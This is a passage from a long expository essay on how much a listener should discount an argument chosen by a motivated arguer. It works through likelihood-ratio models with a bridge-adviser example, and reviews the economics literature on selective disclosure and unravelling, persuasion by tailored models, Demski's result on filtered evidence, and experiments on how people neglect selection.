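|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 53% | 2,000 | 99.6% |
| 10 | 4.9 | 35% | 893 | 99% |
| 100 | 1.15 | 11% | 100 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 10% | 10.5 | 54% |
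| 10,000 | 1.00 | 10% | 1.6 | 15% |

How much she learns from a passing argument depends on N times f, the average number of passing arguments in the pool when the conclusion is false. If this product is far below 1, a search for a passing argument for a false conclusion usually fails, so success is informative. In that case, if a true conclusion would almost certainly yield a passing argument, the ratio is roughly 1 divided by N times f. If the product is 2 or 3, the search usually succeeds whether or not the conclusion is true, so she learns little from its success.

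The figures are illustrative. The calculation is based on the assumptions that she knows N, t and f, that every candidate has the same pass rate, and that the adviser knows which arguments she would pass. It is also based on the assumption that the adviser would have taken the job and searched equally hard whether or not the bridge will pay. If good advisers turn down hopeless projects, then this adviser's decision to take the job is some evidence that the bridge will pay.

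John Ioannidis used this formula in his 2005 paper *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* for the case where several teams independently test the same hypothesis. There, t is a study's power, or its chance of detecting a real effect, and f is its false alarm rate. If the power is 80% and the false alarm rate is 5%, a positive result from a single study has a likelihood ratio of 16. If ten teams test the hypothesis and we hear only that at least one found an effect, the ratio is about 2.5, because ten tests of a false hypothesis produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time.

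Goodman and Greenland (2007) objected that Ioannidis's model greatly understates how much evidence studies provide. Ioannidis (2007) replied that his equations work with any significance threshold, and that he had not assumed all significant results fall close to the usual one. But any model that only records passes and fails treats an argument that barely passes the same as one that passes easily, and a listener who knows how large the search was can use that difference.

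*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) proves that selection can even help such a listener. Suppose the council member scores each argument for how convincing it is. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, and their average is one point higher if the conclusion is true. She sets her pass mark so that she accepts only 5% of false conclusions. If she sees one argument picked at random, she accepts 26% of true conclusions. If she sees the best of ten, she has to raise the pass mark by almost a point to keep accepting only 5% of false conclusions, but she accepts 45% of true ones.

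The result depends on how often extreme errors occur. With exponentially distributed errors, which produce very high scores more often, the same exercise reduces the share of true conclusions she accepts from 13.6% to 13.1%. She also has to know how many arguments the adviser tried.

### Correcting the premises one at a time

Someone who hears a selected argument can't allow for the selection by lowering her credence in each premise, even if she lowers each one by exactly the right amount.

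In the case with a hundred candidates and f = 0.02, her credence in the conclusion should be 11%. Suppose, for simplicity, that all ten premises are true if the conclusion is true, and that exactly one is false if the conclusion is false, with each premise equally likely to be the false one. The 89% chance of a false premise is then about 9% for each premise, so her credence in each should be 91%. That is only about four points below the 95% she started with. But if she multiplies the ten corrected figures as though they were independent, she gets just under 40% for the probability that all ten premises are true, more than three times the correct 11%.

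The multiplication fails because the premises are not independent. In this example the doubts never overlap, which is the worst case in Adams's theorem. She has to apply the discount to the argument as a whole.

If the bridge will lose money, the adviser's conclusion is false, so every valid draft has a false premise, including the drafts the council member never saw. One draft may overstate traffic and another may understate the cost of repairs. When the adviser replaces a premise that the council member would have rejected, the error moves to another part of the argument, where she may not notice it.

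Her errors on different candidates can also be correlated, because the same blind spot may affect her judgement of many of them. Suppose that for one false conclusion in ten, she has a blind spot that lets through a fifth of the candidates, and that for the other nine she catches every error. The average pass rate is still 0.02, but a search through a hundred candidates succeeds for only one false conclusion in ten, instead of 87% of them, and the likelihood ratio is about 10 instead of 1.15. If every candidate passes for one true conclusion in five and none passes for the rest, the ratio falls to 2. So even if she knew N and both average pass rates exactly, she would still need to know how strongly her mistakes are correlated.

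### The best-looking argument and the tailored argument

An adviser who writes many drafts and keeps the one that looks best will tend to pick one that looks better than it is. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that if we estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate, we should expect to be disappointed, even if none of the estimates is biased. This is a form of regression to the mean, because the option that comes top usually owes part of its score to luck. The reference page *Optimizer's curse* quotes the paper's example of three options that are all worth exactly zero, where each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. With ten such options, the average would be about 1.5, and with a hundred about 2.5.

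Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move every estimate towards the value expected beforehand. For example, if the true values vary as much as the errors do, each estimate should move halfway back to the average. Smith and Winkler used a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University. Such an analysis can use the spread of all the estimates to estimate how far to move each one. The council member can't do this because she sees only one argument.

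The remedy also doesn't carry over for another reason. If the options have separate values and we know how those values vary, the corrected estimate for the winner is the same whether it was chosen from three options or a hundred, because the other options add no information about it. But arguments for the bridge all concern the same fact, whether the bridge will pay. N remains in the formula for arguments because the number of drafts affects how likely the adviser was to find a good-looking argument if the bridge won't pay.

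The harm from picking the best-looking argument also depends on how extreme the errors can be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies a measure that equals the true goal plus a discrepancy. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Here, the goal is an argument's real merit and the measure is how good it looks. If the discrepancies are normally distributed, merit and appearance become less closely related among the best-looking arguments, but only very slowly. If the discrepancies follow a power law, and so are occasionally enormous, the relationship can reverse, so that choosing an even better-looking argument means choosing a worse one.

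El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that under such conditions even an excellent measure doesn't justify being very selective. If the measure has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal, picking from less than the top 14% may do harm. Picking safely from the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

They mostly assume that the size of the discrepancy is unrelated to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption and construct a case where large discrepancies tend to occur when the goal is low. In that case, selecting harder on the measure drives the goal towards its minimum. Something similar seems plausible for arguments, since an argument with little merit has the most room to look better than it is. But Majka and El-Mhamdi say they have not yet considered settings with a malicious player, and the bridge adviser may be malicious.

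An adviser who knows the council member's mistakes can do more harm than one who just picks the draft that looks best. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI*, a 2020 paper, summarises a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant that separates these cases. In the "regressional" form of Goodhart's law, the measure doesn't perfectly match the goal, while in the "adversarial" form, someone sets out to game the measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says the regressional form is probably the easiest to beat, and advises "just use Bayes!" That advice is much harder to follow when the errors come from an opponent who knows where the listener goes wrong.

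A small pool of candidate arguments protects the council member only if the adviser doesn't know what she gets wrong. Suppose the adviser builds an argument on her false memory of how quickly the loan for the region's last bridge was repaid. Such an argument might pass 90% of the time for a true conclusion and 60% of the time for a false one. Even if the adviser wrote only one draft, the likelihood ratio is just 1.5, and her credence should rise from 10% to about 14%. If she had relied on the ordinary pass rates and reasoned that a single draft needs no discount, she would have ended up at 53%.

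### Weak arguments from capable arguers

If the council member expects a good argument and gets a poor one, she should usually become less confident in the conclusion. This can be true even if the poor argument by itself slightly supports the conclusion.

*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) uses a game, also run as an experiment, to show why it matters how evidence was selected. A contestant sees five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, that are hidden from a judge. The contestant wants the judge to conclude that the sticks' average length is more than 5 inches, and may show the judge one stick. Suppose every length was equally likely beforehand and the contestant shows a 6-inch stick. If the contestant picked it at random, the other four should average 5 inches, so the expected average of all five is 5.2. But if the contestant always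 shows the longest stick, the other four are all shorter than 6 inches and should average 3.5, so the expected average of all five is 4.0. To persuade a judge who knows this strategy that the expected average is above 5 inches, the contestant would need to show a stick longer than about 7.7 inches.

In Barnett and colleagues' mathematical model, a speaker tends to choose statements with a high value of U = U_epi + β × U_pers. U_epi measures how well the statement points a literal-minded listener to the truth, U_pers measures how well it points that listener to the speaker's preferred conclusion, and β is the strength of the speaker's wish to persuade. A listener who thinks β is zero makes no allowance for a hidden agenda. If she thinks β is large, she expects the strongest case that fits the facts, so a weak case suggests to her that there is no stronger one.

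In *Damned by Faint Praise*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) illustrate the general condition for an omission to count against a claim with a reference letter for James, who has applied to study mathematics. His mathematics teacher writes only that he is punctual and polite. The letter should lower our opinion of his mathematics if the teacher was more likely to leave out the subject when James is bad at it than when he is good at it. Suppose the teacher would praise James's mathematics 80% of the time if he were good at it, and never if he were bad at it. The omission then has a likelihood ratio of one-fifth, which lowers a 50% credence that he is good at mathematics to 17%. The same letter from a tutor who meets James once a term and knows nothing about his mathematics would tell us almost nothing about it.

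The N, t, f model can describe a weak argument as one that fails the council member's check. If the adviser knows her standards and still presents a failing argument, every candidate must have failed. With ten candidates and the original pass rates, this happens 11% of the time for a true conclusion and 82% of the time for a false one, so her credence falls from 10% to 1.4%. If the adviser had only one candidate, it would fall only to 8.3%. A larger pool therefore makes a passing argument weaker evidence for the conclusion and a failing argument stronger evidence against it. If an argument fails when the adviser had a hundred candidates to choose from, the council member should be almost certain that the conclusion is false.

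Yudkowsky uses this inference in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* when he says that, in a way, nobody can really trust the theory of natural selection until they have listened to creationists for five minutes. Creationists have every reason to present their best case, so its weakness is evidence for the theory. The inference depends on the adviser's competence, though, because a careless adviser might overlook a good argument, and one who misjudges the audience might leave it out.

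### No evidence or weak evidence

In the parable of the two boxes in *The Bottom Line*, the last line on the hired arguer's sheet has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it is almost no evidence. The parable can leave the impression that this is true of selected arguments in general.

An argument from a hired arguer is weak evidence for its conclusion, but it is still evidence, because the listener learns that the arguer could find a convincing case. For many false claims, a clever arguer with ordinary resources can't find one. If it were usually easy to convince her of false things, that would suggest she is convinced by the wrong things.

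Both positions follow from the same formula, with different values of N and f. The likelihood ratio is about 1 if the search succeeds almost every time, because N times f is large, or if the listener can't tell good arguments from bad ones, so that f equals t and N makes no difference. Scott Alexander describes the second case in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, using the example of cranks' books about ancient history. He reasons that if a false argument sounds just as convincing to him as a true one, convincingness is no evidence, and he should not change his mind however good the argument seems. People who defend the weak-evidence view have in mind a listener who can spot some errors, so that f is well below t, and an arguer who can't try thousands of drafts, so that N times f is modest. The example with ten candidates and a ratio of 4.9 is a case of this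 kind.

The formula supports the weak-evidence view as a general claim, since the ratio is always above 1 if t is greater than f. But with f = 0.02 and a thousand candidates, the ratio exceeds 1 by only about two parts in a billion, so it makes no practical difference whether we call the argument weak evidence or no evidence.

As Davis points out, a true conclusion usually has more good arguments than a false one. With a hundred candidates and the original pass rates, a true conclusion would have about twenty passing arguments and a false one about two. But a listener who sees only one passing argument can't tell whether there are twenty or two.

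A comment under *The Bottom Line* says the essay was mainly about the evidence we should draw from our own conclusions, but that a reader of someone else's article does need to know about any sampling bias in its arguments. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* adds that people annoyed by an opposing argument usually already know the subject and their own side's best arguments. They have no reason to assume that the arguer is hiding more facts that favour their side, so they have to deal with the facts in front of them. Someone new to the subject who has heard only one side has much more reason to be wary.

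N and f can also differ between two claims by the same adviser. Suppose the adviser argues that more than a million vehicles took the ferry last year. The ferry company publishes its figures, so if the claim is false, the council member would accept few arguments for it. An argument she does accept is good evidence that the claim is true. When arguing about traffic twenty years from now, the adviser can choose among dozens of defensible forecasts and combine them in thousands of ways. If even one combination in a thousand would persuade her of a false conclusion, N times f is above 1, and an argument she cannot fault should hardly change her mind about the bridge.

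## What the listener needs to know about the arguer

To calculate how much to discount an argument, the council member has to know what the adviser wants her to believe, how many arguments the adviser could try, what else the adviser could have shown her, and how often she approves an argument for a false conclusion. Usually she knows only the first, which she can infer from who the adviser's client is.

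The listener can roughly estimate the size of the search from the effort it would take. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) treats producing persuasive messages as a computational problem and identifies finding them, whether people or machines do it, as a main part of the effort. A firm whose software drafts and tests arguments overnight can choose from far more candidates than a lone consultant with a week to spare, but the listener may not know which she is dealing with.

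Her own error rate is harder to estimate, because approving a bad argument feels the same as approving a good one. In the earlier ten-candidate example, approving an argument raised her credence from 10% to 35%. If she approved 10% of arguments for false conclusions instead of 2%, her approval should raise her credence only to 13%. She could test herself on twenty arguments for conclusions that a colleague knows to be false. But even if she rejected all twenty, her error rate could still be 10%, since someone with that error rate has a 12% chance of doing so. The test arguments would also have to be as good as the adviser's.

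### Silence from someone who has the facts

The adviser's omissions can also be evidence. Suppose an engineer's report grades the bridge's prospects as good, fair or poor, and the council member thinks the three grades equally likely. If she saw the report, her credence that the bridge will pay for itself would be 90% for a good grade, 50% for fair and 10% for poor. The adviser has the report and wants her credence to be as high as possible, but can only show the report or withhold it, not alter it.

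If the listener drew no conclusion from silence, her credence would stay at the average, 50%. An adviser with a good report would then show it to raise her credence to 90%. So if the adviser shows nothing, the report must be fair or poor, and her credence should fall to 30%. But then an adviser with a fair report would rather show it and raise her credence to 50%. Silence therefore means the report is poor, and her credence should be 10%. An adviser with a poor report gains nothing by hiding it, so the listener learns the grade in every case.

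Economists call this unravelling. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with a seller of apples who may keep quiet but may not lie. A box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller says it contains at least six. Buyers should conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, they should assume the box is empty. Grossman chose a monopolist who will never meet these customers again, because such a seller has the strongest incentive to mislead them.

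In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves the result for a salesman with any number of facts about a product. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he won't choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full truth would. This means the buyer never underrates a product. If she understands his strategy, she is also right on average, so she can't overrate some products without underrating others. She therefore never overrates a product, and the salesman gains nothing by hiding anything that matters.

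For qualities that nobody can verify, such as how well a car is built, Grossman gives a similar argument about warranties. If breakdowns are easy to observe and bad cars break down more often, buyers should suspect a seller who offers less than a full warranty. The council member could likewise ask the adviser to be paid out of future tolls. A refusal would be weaker evidence than in Grossman's model, though, because an adviser who believes in the bridge may still be unable to wait twenty years for the money.

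### Silence from someone who may have nothing to show

The argument in Duke University's *Unravelling result* (2025) assumes that the speaker always has the information, that the listener knows this, and that disclosing it costs nothing. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) tried to explain why managers withhold information whose release would affect their firm's share price but not its future earnings. One explanation is that investors don't know whether the manager has any information.

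Suppose there is only a 50% chance that the engineer wrote a report. An adviser with a good or fair report still shows it, but one with a poor report now stays silent. An adviser may therefore be silent because no report exists (probability 1/2), in which case the council member's credence should be 50%, or because the report is poor (probability 1/6), in which case it should be 10%. The weighted average is 40%, which is too high if the report is poor and too low if there is no report. An adviser with a fair report shows it because the council member's credence will then be 50% rather than 40%.

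Duke University's *Strategic withholding* (2025) calls this giving the silent speaker the "benefit of doubt". The benefit shrinks as the listener becomes more certain that the speaker has something to hide. With a 90% chance that a report exists, silence would lower the listener's credence to 20%.

Bad news from another source can also prompt a silent speaker to disclose. Jung and Kwon, in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, consider investors who learn of bad news independently. If managers then release information that is less bad than investors feared, investors can infer that the managers had been withholding it. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) explores how unravelling can also fail when the speaker doesn't know what the audience wants to hear. For example, a forecast of heavy lorry traffic might please councillors who want toll income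 and alarm those who live near the bridge.

### An arguer with a vast pool

Each account of silence applies to a different part of the bridge adviser's vast pool of arguments. An adviser who could write hundreds of arguments for the bridge can't plausibly claim to have none, so the council member should treat silence, or a feeble argument, much as Grossman's customers treat an unlabelled box. But she doesn't know whether the adviser has also seen a damaging traffic survey, so Dye's exception applies and the adviser loses little by keeping quiet about it.

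The listener also has to allow for how little she can take in. Milgrom considers a buyer who can absorb only some of the salesman's facts. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst she has seen. This assumption works because she knows how many facts there are. Milgrom mentions the case where the buyer can't verify that number as a promising way to model concealment, but doesn't explore it.

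Gao (2022), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, shows how much depends on that number. Suppose the adviser has a file on similar bridges elsewhere. Three-quarters of the bridges in the file made money if the new bridge will pay, and one-quarter did if it won't. The file covers either 40 bridges or 120, and the council member thinks each size is equally likely. She is initially 50% confident that the new bridge will pay.

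If the project will pay and the file is small, the adviser can show 30 successes and 10 failures. If it won't pay and the file is large, the adviser has 30 successes and 90 failures, but can drop 80 of the failures to show the same record. A council member who sees this record can't tell the two cases apart, so her credence should stay at 50%. If she knew that the file covered 120 bridges, the trick would fail, because good prospects would have produced 90 successes.

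In Gao's model, the listener's uncertainty about how much data the speaker has helps speakers with a lot of data and a bad case. It harms speakers with little data and a good case, because the listener suspects them even though they disclose everything. When the listener knows how much data the speaker has, every attempt to mislead her fails.

*Strategic Argumentation* (Dziuda, 2006) adds uncertainty about the speaker's aim. An expert has arguments for and against an option, and the listener can verify each argument she sees but not how many there are. She also doesn't know whether the expert is honest and reveals every argument, or is a persuader who favours the option. The persuader also reveals some arguments against the option, because an honest expert would rarely have arguments on only one side. Knowing this, the listener bases her decision on the number of favourable arguments and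 ignores the unfavourable ones, unless the report is very balanced. So the council member shouldn't be reassured when the adviser admits that the bridge will spoil the view.

If the expert might favour either option, a report with only a few arguments is useless to Dziuda's listener, because she can't tell which side's arguments the expert has left out. She also does better if she is familiar with the subject, since she can then guess how many arguments to expect. For the same reason, she may learn more from a poorly informed persuader than from a well-informed one.

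These models help when the listener doesn't know what pool the arguer selected from, but they assume that listeners read each item correctly. In Gao's model, a successful bridge counts as a success no matter who reports it, and the arguer can't change how many successful bridges there are. But the adviser can make up arguments as well as collect them, and the council member approves some that have a false premise.

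### Choosing how to read facts everyone knows

An arguer can also persuade without hiding anything. The council member may already know all the facts and rely on the adviser only to interpret them. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) study a persuader who proposes interpretations, which they call models. A model assigns a probability to the known facts under each possibility. Its fit is the overall probability it gives those facts, given what the listener already believed. The listener adopts the model with the best fit and then updates her beliefs by Bayes' theorem.

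Suppose the listener thinks there is a 30% chance that the bridge will pay, and everyone knows that ferry traffic rose last year. The adviser claims that traffic rises in every place where a bridge would pay, but in only 18% of other places. If that is right, the probability of the rise was 30% × 1 + 70% × 0.18, or about 43%, and the listener should raise her credence that the bridge will pay to 70%.

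No account with a better fit could raise her credence that much. By Bayes' theorem, her new credence is her old one multiplied by the probability of the facts if the bridge will pay, divided by the fit. Since no probability exceeds 1, her new credence can be at most 30% divided by the fit. An account on which ferry traffic rises every year everywhere has a perfect fit and doesn't change her credence. Schwartzstein and Sunderam call this a trade-off between fit and movement.

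The trade-off limits what the adviser can do if the listener already has a good explanation. If the true account gives the facts a probability of 50%, the adviser's account has to fit them as well, and he can raise her credence to 60% at most. But if the true account gives them a probability of only 5%, he can make her believe almost anything. That is why listeners are easiest to mislead when the truth fits the facts poorly, and why, as Schwartzstein and Sunderam put it, a wrong model often wins.

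A true account can fit detailed facts poorly. If traffic rose or fell at random each year for the last ten years, the exact pattern had a probability of only 1 in 1,024. An adviser who has already seen the pattern can easily invent a story that makes it seem far more likely.

Aina (2024), in *Tailored Stories*, asks what a persuader can do before the facts are known. In Aina's example, a politician tells voters before an election both that the system is fair and that the vote may be rigged. A voter who expects him to win believes the system is fair if officials declare him the winner, and believes the vote was rigged if they don't. Either way, she becomes more confident that he is the legitimate winner.

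If a listener uses a single model and one result would raise her credence, another must lower it, because her present credence is an average of the credences she might end up with. A persuader who offers several models removes this constraint, but Aina proves that a limit remains. Each possible result has a best fit among the models that would give the listener the credence the persuader wants, and the persuader can succeed only if these best fits add up to at least 100%.

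In the bridge example, suppose ferry traffic will either rise or fall next year. The adviser says in advance that a rise would show strong demand and a fall would show drivers are tired of waiting for the ferry. A model that brings the council member from 30% to 60% can have a fit of at most 30/60, or 50%. The two fits add up to exactly 100%, so the adviser can bring her to 60% whatever happens, but no higher. If traffic could rise, fall or stay the same, the limit would be 90%, and with four possible results there would be no limit. If she started at 1%, two possible results could bring her only to 2%, and it would take a hundred to remove the limit.

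These limits apply to a naive listener, who considers only the models she has heard and doesn't ask why the adviser supplied them. Aina shows that the same limits hold for some other listeners, including one who averages the models by Bayes' theorem. The limits depend on a fixed list of possible results. If the adviser can make the listener think that even one impossible result might have happened, they no longer hold. But a listener who knows that the adviser came with a model for each result shouldn't be surprised that one of them fits.

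### Why an argument can be evidence at all

In standard probability theory, reasoning that contains no new facts shouldn't change anyone's mind. The theory requires a credence of 100% in every logical truth, so an ideal reasoner already knows everything that follows from her beliefs. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. If ten premises imply that the bridge will pay for itself, such a reasoner was already at least as confident in that conclusion as in all ten premises together. She could learn from the adviser's facts, or from the adviser's choice to mention them, but not from the reasoning itself.

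Real listeners learn from reasoning. A person asked whether 9,991 is prime might notice that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it and give a credence of 40%, about the share of primes among numbers of that size that aren't divisible by 2, 3 or 5. When someone points out that 97 × 103 = 9,991, the credence drops to zero. The person has learned something that already followed from the rules of arithmetic, not a new fact about the world. Their initial doubt was an example of logical uncertainty.

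How much to discount a selected argument depends partly on these limits, because the listener may have missed some of its flaws. To calculate the discount, the council member has to estimate how likely it is that her own reasoning contains mistakes she can't see.

### Demski's result

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, has argued that a limited reasoner can't fully carry out the usual rule for filtered evidence, which is to update on the fact that this speaker chose to say this. Demski considers a Bayesian listener who hears a series of statements, and argues that her beliefs can't meet all of these conditions:

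- She has a rich hypothesis space, which means she gives some probability to the speaker reciting any list of statements that a computer program could generate.
- She believes the speaker is honest, so she is certain of any statement the speaker makes. The speaker may choose what to say but can't lie.
- Her beliefs are minimally consistent, so her credences in a statement and in its negation never add up to more than 100%.
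- Her beliefs are computable, so a program could calculate any of her credences.

The proof uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A program can list all the theorems that follow from these axioms, so the listener gives some probability to the hypothesis that the speaker is reciting that list. If the speaker keeps reciting theorems in the expected order, the listener's confidence in this hypothesis can rise above 50% after finitely many statements. Then, for each theorem, she is more than 50% confident that the speaker will state it at a particular time. Since she believes the speaker, she must also be more than 50% confident in the theorem.

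Minimal consistency requires her credence in any statement that the axioms disprove to be below 50%. So a program that calculated her credences could separate the theorems from these statements. Logicians have proved that no program can do this for every statement, so her beliefs are not computable.

Demski calls the result a "Theorem(/Conjecture)" and gives only an informal proof sketch. The speaker in it recites a list that a simple program could produce, and is neither dishonest nor especially clever. Trusting the speaker a little less doesn't help the listener much. If she were only 90% confident in each statement the speaker makes, she would face the same problem once her confidence in the list hypothesis passed 56%.

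One objection to the result was that the listener might be sure the speaker is listing theorems but mistaken about which statements are theorems. She might think there's a 99% chance the speaker will deny some theorem that hasn't come up yet. Demski replied that the hypothesis in question is a particular program, which fixes everything the speaker will say. If she believes it with more than 50% confidence, she can't also expect the speaker to deny one of its outputs.

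A critic then argued that the trouble came from expecting the listener to know now everything that such a program will eventually produce, and had little to do with honesty or filtered evidence. Nobody, the critic said, can have a perfect model of a speaker whose future statements are too hard to work out. Demski answered that the listener can have a perfect model of the speaker among her hypotheses under any one of the conditions, and that the contradiction appears only when the conditions are combined. In Bayesian theory, a hypothesis has all its implications whether or not anyone has worked them out.

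Demski agreed, however, that a research paper would better present the result as a negative finding about an earlier method of assigning credences to mathematical statements. That method resists a hostile speaker who tries to push someone's credences back and forth by choosing which proofs to show. Demski's argument suggests that the method can't be extended to learn from richer patterns in what the speaker says.

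The critic seems right that selection isn't the source of the problem, since the speaker in the proof needn't be trying to persuade anyone. The result still matters for selected arguments, because the rule for filtered evidence requires a model of the speaker. The result rules out a computable method that considers every possible speaker and keeps all the listener's beliefs consistent with what those speakers might say, but it doesn't prevent her from discounting a single argument from one adviser.

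In practice, the council member considers only a few hypotheses about the adviser. She might ask only whether the adviser tried ten drafts or a thousand, and whether the adviser knows which mistakes she tends to make. She can do that calculation on paper, and it may be good enough for a decision about the bridge. But if the adviser is using a method she hasn't considered, her answer will be wrong, and she won't be able to tell from the calculation itself.

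## Whether people discount selected arguments

Few people who hear a selected argument estimate N, t and f. Experiments can show whether their unaided judgement still comes close to the right answer. In several experiments, participants, unlike the council member, knew how the evidence had been chosen.

### Hearing one side of a case

In some disputes, a reader knows that one side's arguments are missing and can easily guess what they are. For *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave students summaries of six legal disputes. In one, a union official sues a drugstore chain for false arrest after a manager had him handcuffed for refusing to stop talking to employees on the shop floor. Some students acted as jurors, reading the background and both sides' arguments and then voting. Others read the background and at most one side's arguments, then predicted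 how many of twenty jurors had voted for the plaintiff. The instructions repeatedly told the students making predictions that the jurors had more information than they did.

The arguments added no facts to the background, so a student who had read one side could have worked out most of what the other would say. In the first experiment, with 137 students, those who read only the plaintiff's arguments still predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff on average, while those who read only the defendant's predicted 9.5. In another experiment, with 203 students, actors playing the lawyers gave filmed speeches of nearly four minutes, and the two averages were 12.6 and 7.7.

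Reading only one side also made students more confident. Each student gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes. In the first experiment, the ranges averaged 10.4 votes for students who had read one side and 11.1 for those who had read both, although the students who had read one side made no more accurate predictions. Brenner and colleagues suggest that people feel surer when their information is consistent, and one side's case usually is. The bias was largest when both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments.

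In a fourth experiment, with 149 students, half first ticked a box to say whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. This question reduced the gap between the plaintiff's readers and the defendant's readers from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, the students who were asked expected the unseen arguments to be only slightly weaker. They could judge the missing side reasonably well, but many didn't do so until asked.

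The students knew that their information was one-sided, but they also knew that the experimenters had assigned the sides at random. Nobody had searched a pool of arguments for the one most likely to persuade them.

### Numbers missing from the screen

An experiment with numbers can measure the error more exactly because it has a correct answer. In *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020), a computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as the guess, adding others only if there were fewer than three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before starting.

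In one task, the first number was 150. Participants who guessed "above" then saw 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so each should count as 70, and the best estimate of the average of all six was 110. The four visible numbers averaged 130. The 74 participants in this condition gave a median answer of 120. A control group of 38, who saw the missing numbers displayed as 70s, gave a median answer of 110. Over all eight tasks, the first group's estimates were typically about halfway between the right answer and the average of the visible numbers.

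However, few individuals made half a correction. In this condition and two similar ones, about half the participants applied a stable rule, and 87% of those made either the full correction or none. Listeners can therefore discount selected arguments on average even when some of them make no allowance for selection.

Enke then tested whether people find the correction too hard or never think of the missing numbers. In one version, the computer hid four of eight numbers at random, so there was no selection to correct for, but many participants still averaged only the numbers they could see. In another version, participants neglected the missing numbers more when the sets were more complicated, even though the missing values were just as easy to work out. An on-screen reminder to consider the unseen numbers cut the neglect by about half, while feedback on six earlier tasks made no difference.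 These results suggest that participants often didn't think of the missing numbers. If the same is true of arguments, a council member who is checking ten premises will have less attention left for the drafts she never saw.

People make similar mistakes when they learn from others' results. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found strong neglect of selection in an investment game where players could see how others' investments had turned out. The neglect was worse when the other players were more sophisticated.

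### Senders with a pool to choose from

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the model with N, t and f. In it, 414 students played a game in pairs. An urn was equally likely to be red or yellow, and one player, the sender, saw which it was and saw N balls drawn from it. Each ball carried a letter, and 45% of the balls in a red urn were As, compared with 10% in a yellow one. The sender could show the receiver at most one ball in some versions and at most three in others. Senders earned more if the receiver became more confident that the urn was red, while receivers earned more for accuracy. Both players knew N and each other's aims.

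When the sender can show one ball, an A corresponds to an argument that passes the listener's check, with t = 0.45 and f = 0.10. If the sender has only one ball, an A has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 and should raise the receiver's credence in a red urn from 50% to 82%. If the sender has fifty balls, even a yellow urn provides at least one A more than 99% of the time, so an A from a sender who always shows the best ball should leave the credence at about 50%. After seeing an A, receivers guessed 82% on average with one ball, as they should have, but 64% with fifty.

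Some of that remaining confidence was reasonable, because not every sender chose the most misleading ball. Farina and colleagues identified a minority of "deception-averse" senders who showed their best balls when the urn was red but often showed bad ones when it was yellow. These made up 17% of senders in the version where senders could show three of fifty balls. Given how senders actually behaved, receivers who could see one ball out of fifty should have lowered their guesses by about 26 points for balls of equal quality, but they lowered them by 17. In the other comparisons between small and large pools, receivers made between 64% and 80% of the ideal correction.

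These results probably show people near their best, because the receivers knew the size of the pool and the sender's aim, and the analysis uses only the last fifteen of thirty rounds. By then, players had repeatedly learned the colour of the urn and seen every ball the sender had. If the council member in the earlier example with a hundred candidates made two-thirds of the right correction, her credence would fall from 53% to about 25%, instead of the correct 11%.

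People also infer too little from what a speaker leaves out. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the unravelling argument, which says that a listener should assume the worst about anything an informed speaker withholds. In their game, senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of missing information unless they had repeated feedback. Senders predicted receivers' reactions accurately on average, and their predictions correlated strongly with how much they withheld.

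When a speaker discloses some facts but not others, the omissions should seem more suspicious, because the speaker has shown that they can disclose. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, some senders had one attribute they could reveal and others had two. Senders with two expected receivers to be especially doubtful about the second if they revealed only the first, so they disclosed more bad news than senders with one. But the receivers did not become more sceptical. A bridge adviser who gives detailed traffic figures and never mentions repairs might benefit from the same mistake.

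Farina and colleagues found that receivers made errors of about the same size whether senders withheld evidence or selected it, but selection distorted receivers' guesses more overall because it was much more common. With ten or fifty balls available, senders showed nearly as many as the rules allowed, so requiring them to show more would have changed little.

### Weak cases and what is missing from them

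Listeners do better when they expect a strong argument and hear a weak one. A weak argument should count against the conclusion if the speaker would have given a better one if they had one. Harris and colleagues tested this with the reference letter for James. They asked 95 students at Cardiff University to read his application and rate from 0 to 100 whether he should be accepted to study mathematics. All of them later read that he was punctual and did his best to look smart.

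The ratings fell when this sentence came from his mathematics teacher, but didn't change reliably when it came from a tutor who met him once a term. If the teacher had already praised his mathematical ability, the same sentence raised the ratings slightly. When students explained their answers, some mentioned what the letter had left out. The evidence that the teacher and the tutor had different effects is fairly weak, though, because the difference was statistically significant only in a one-sided test.

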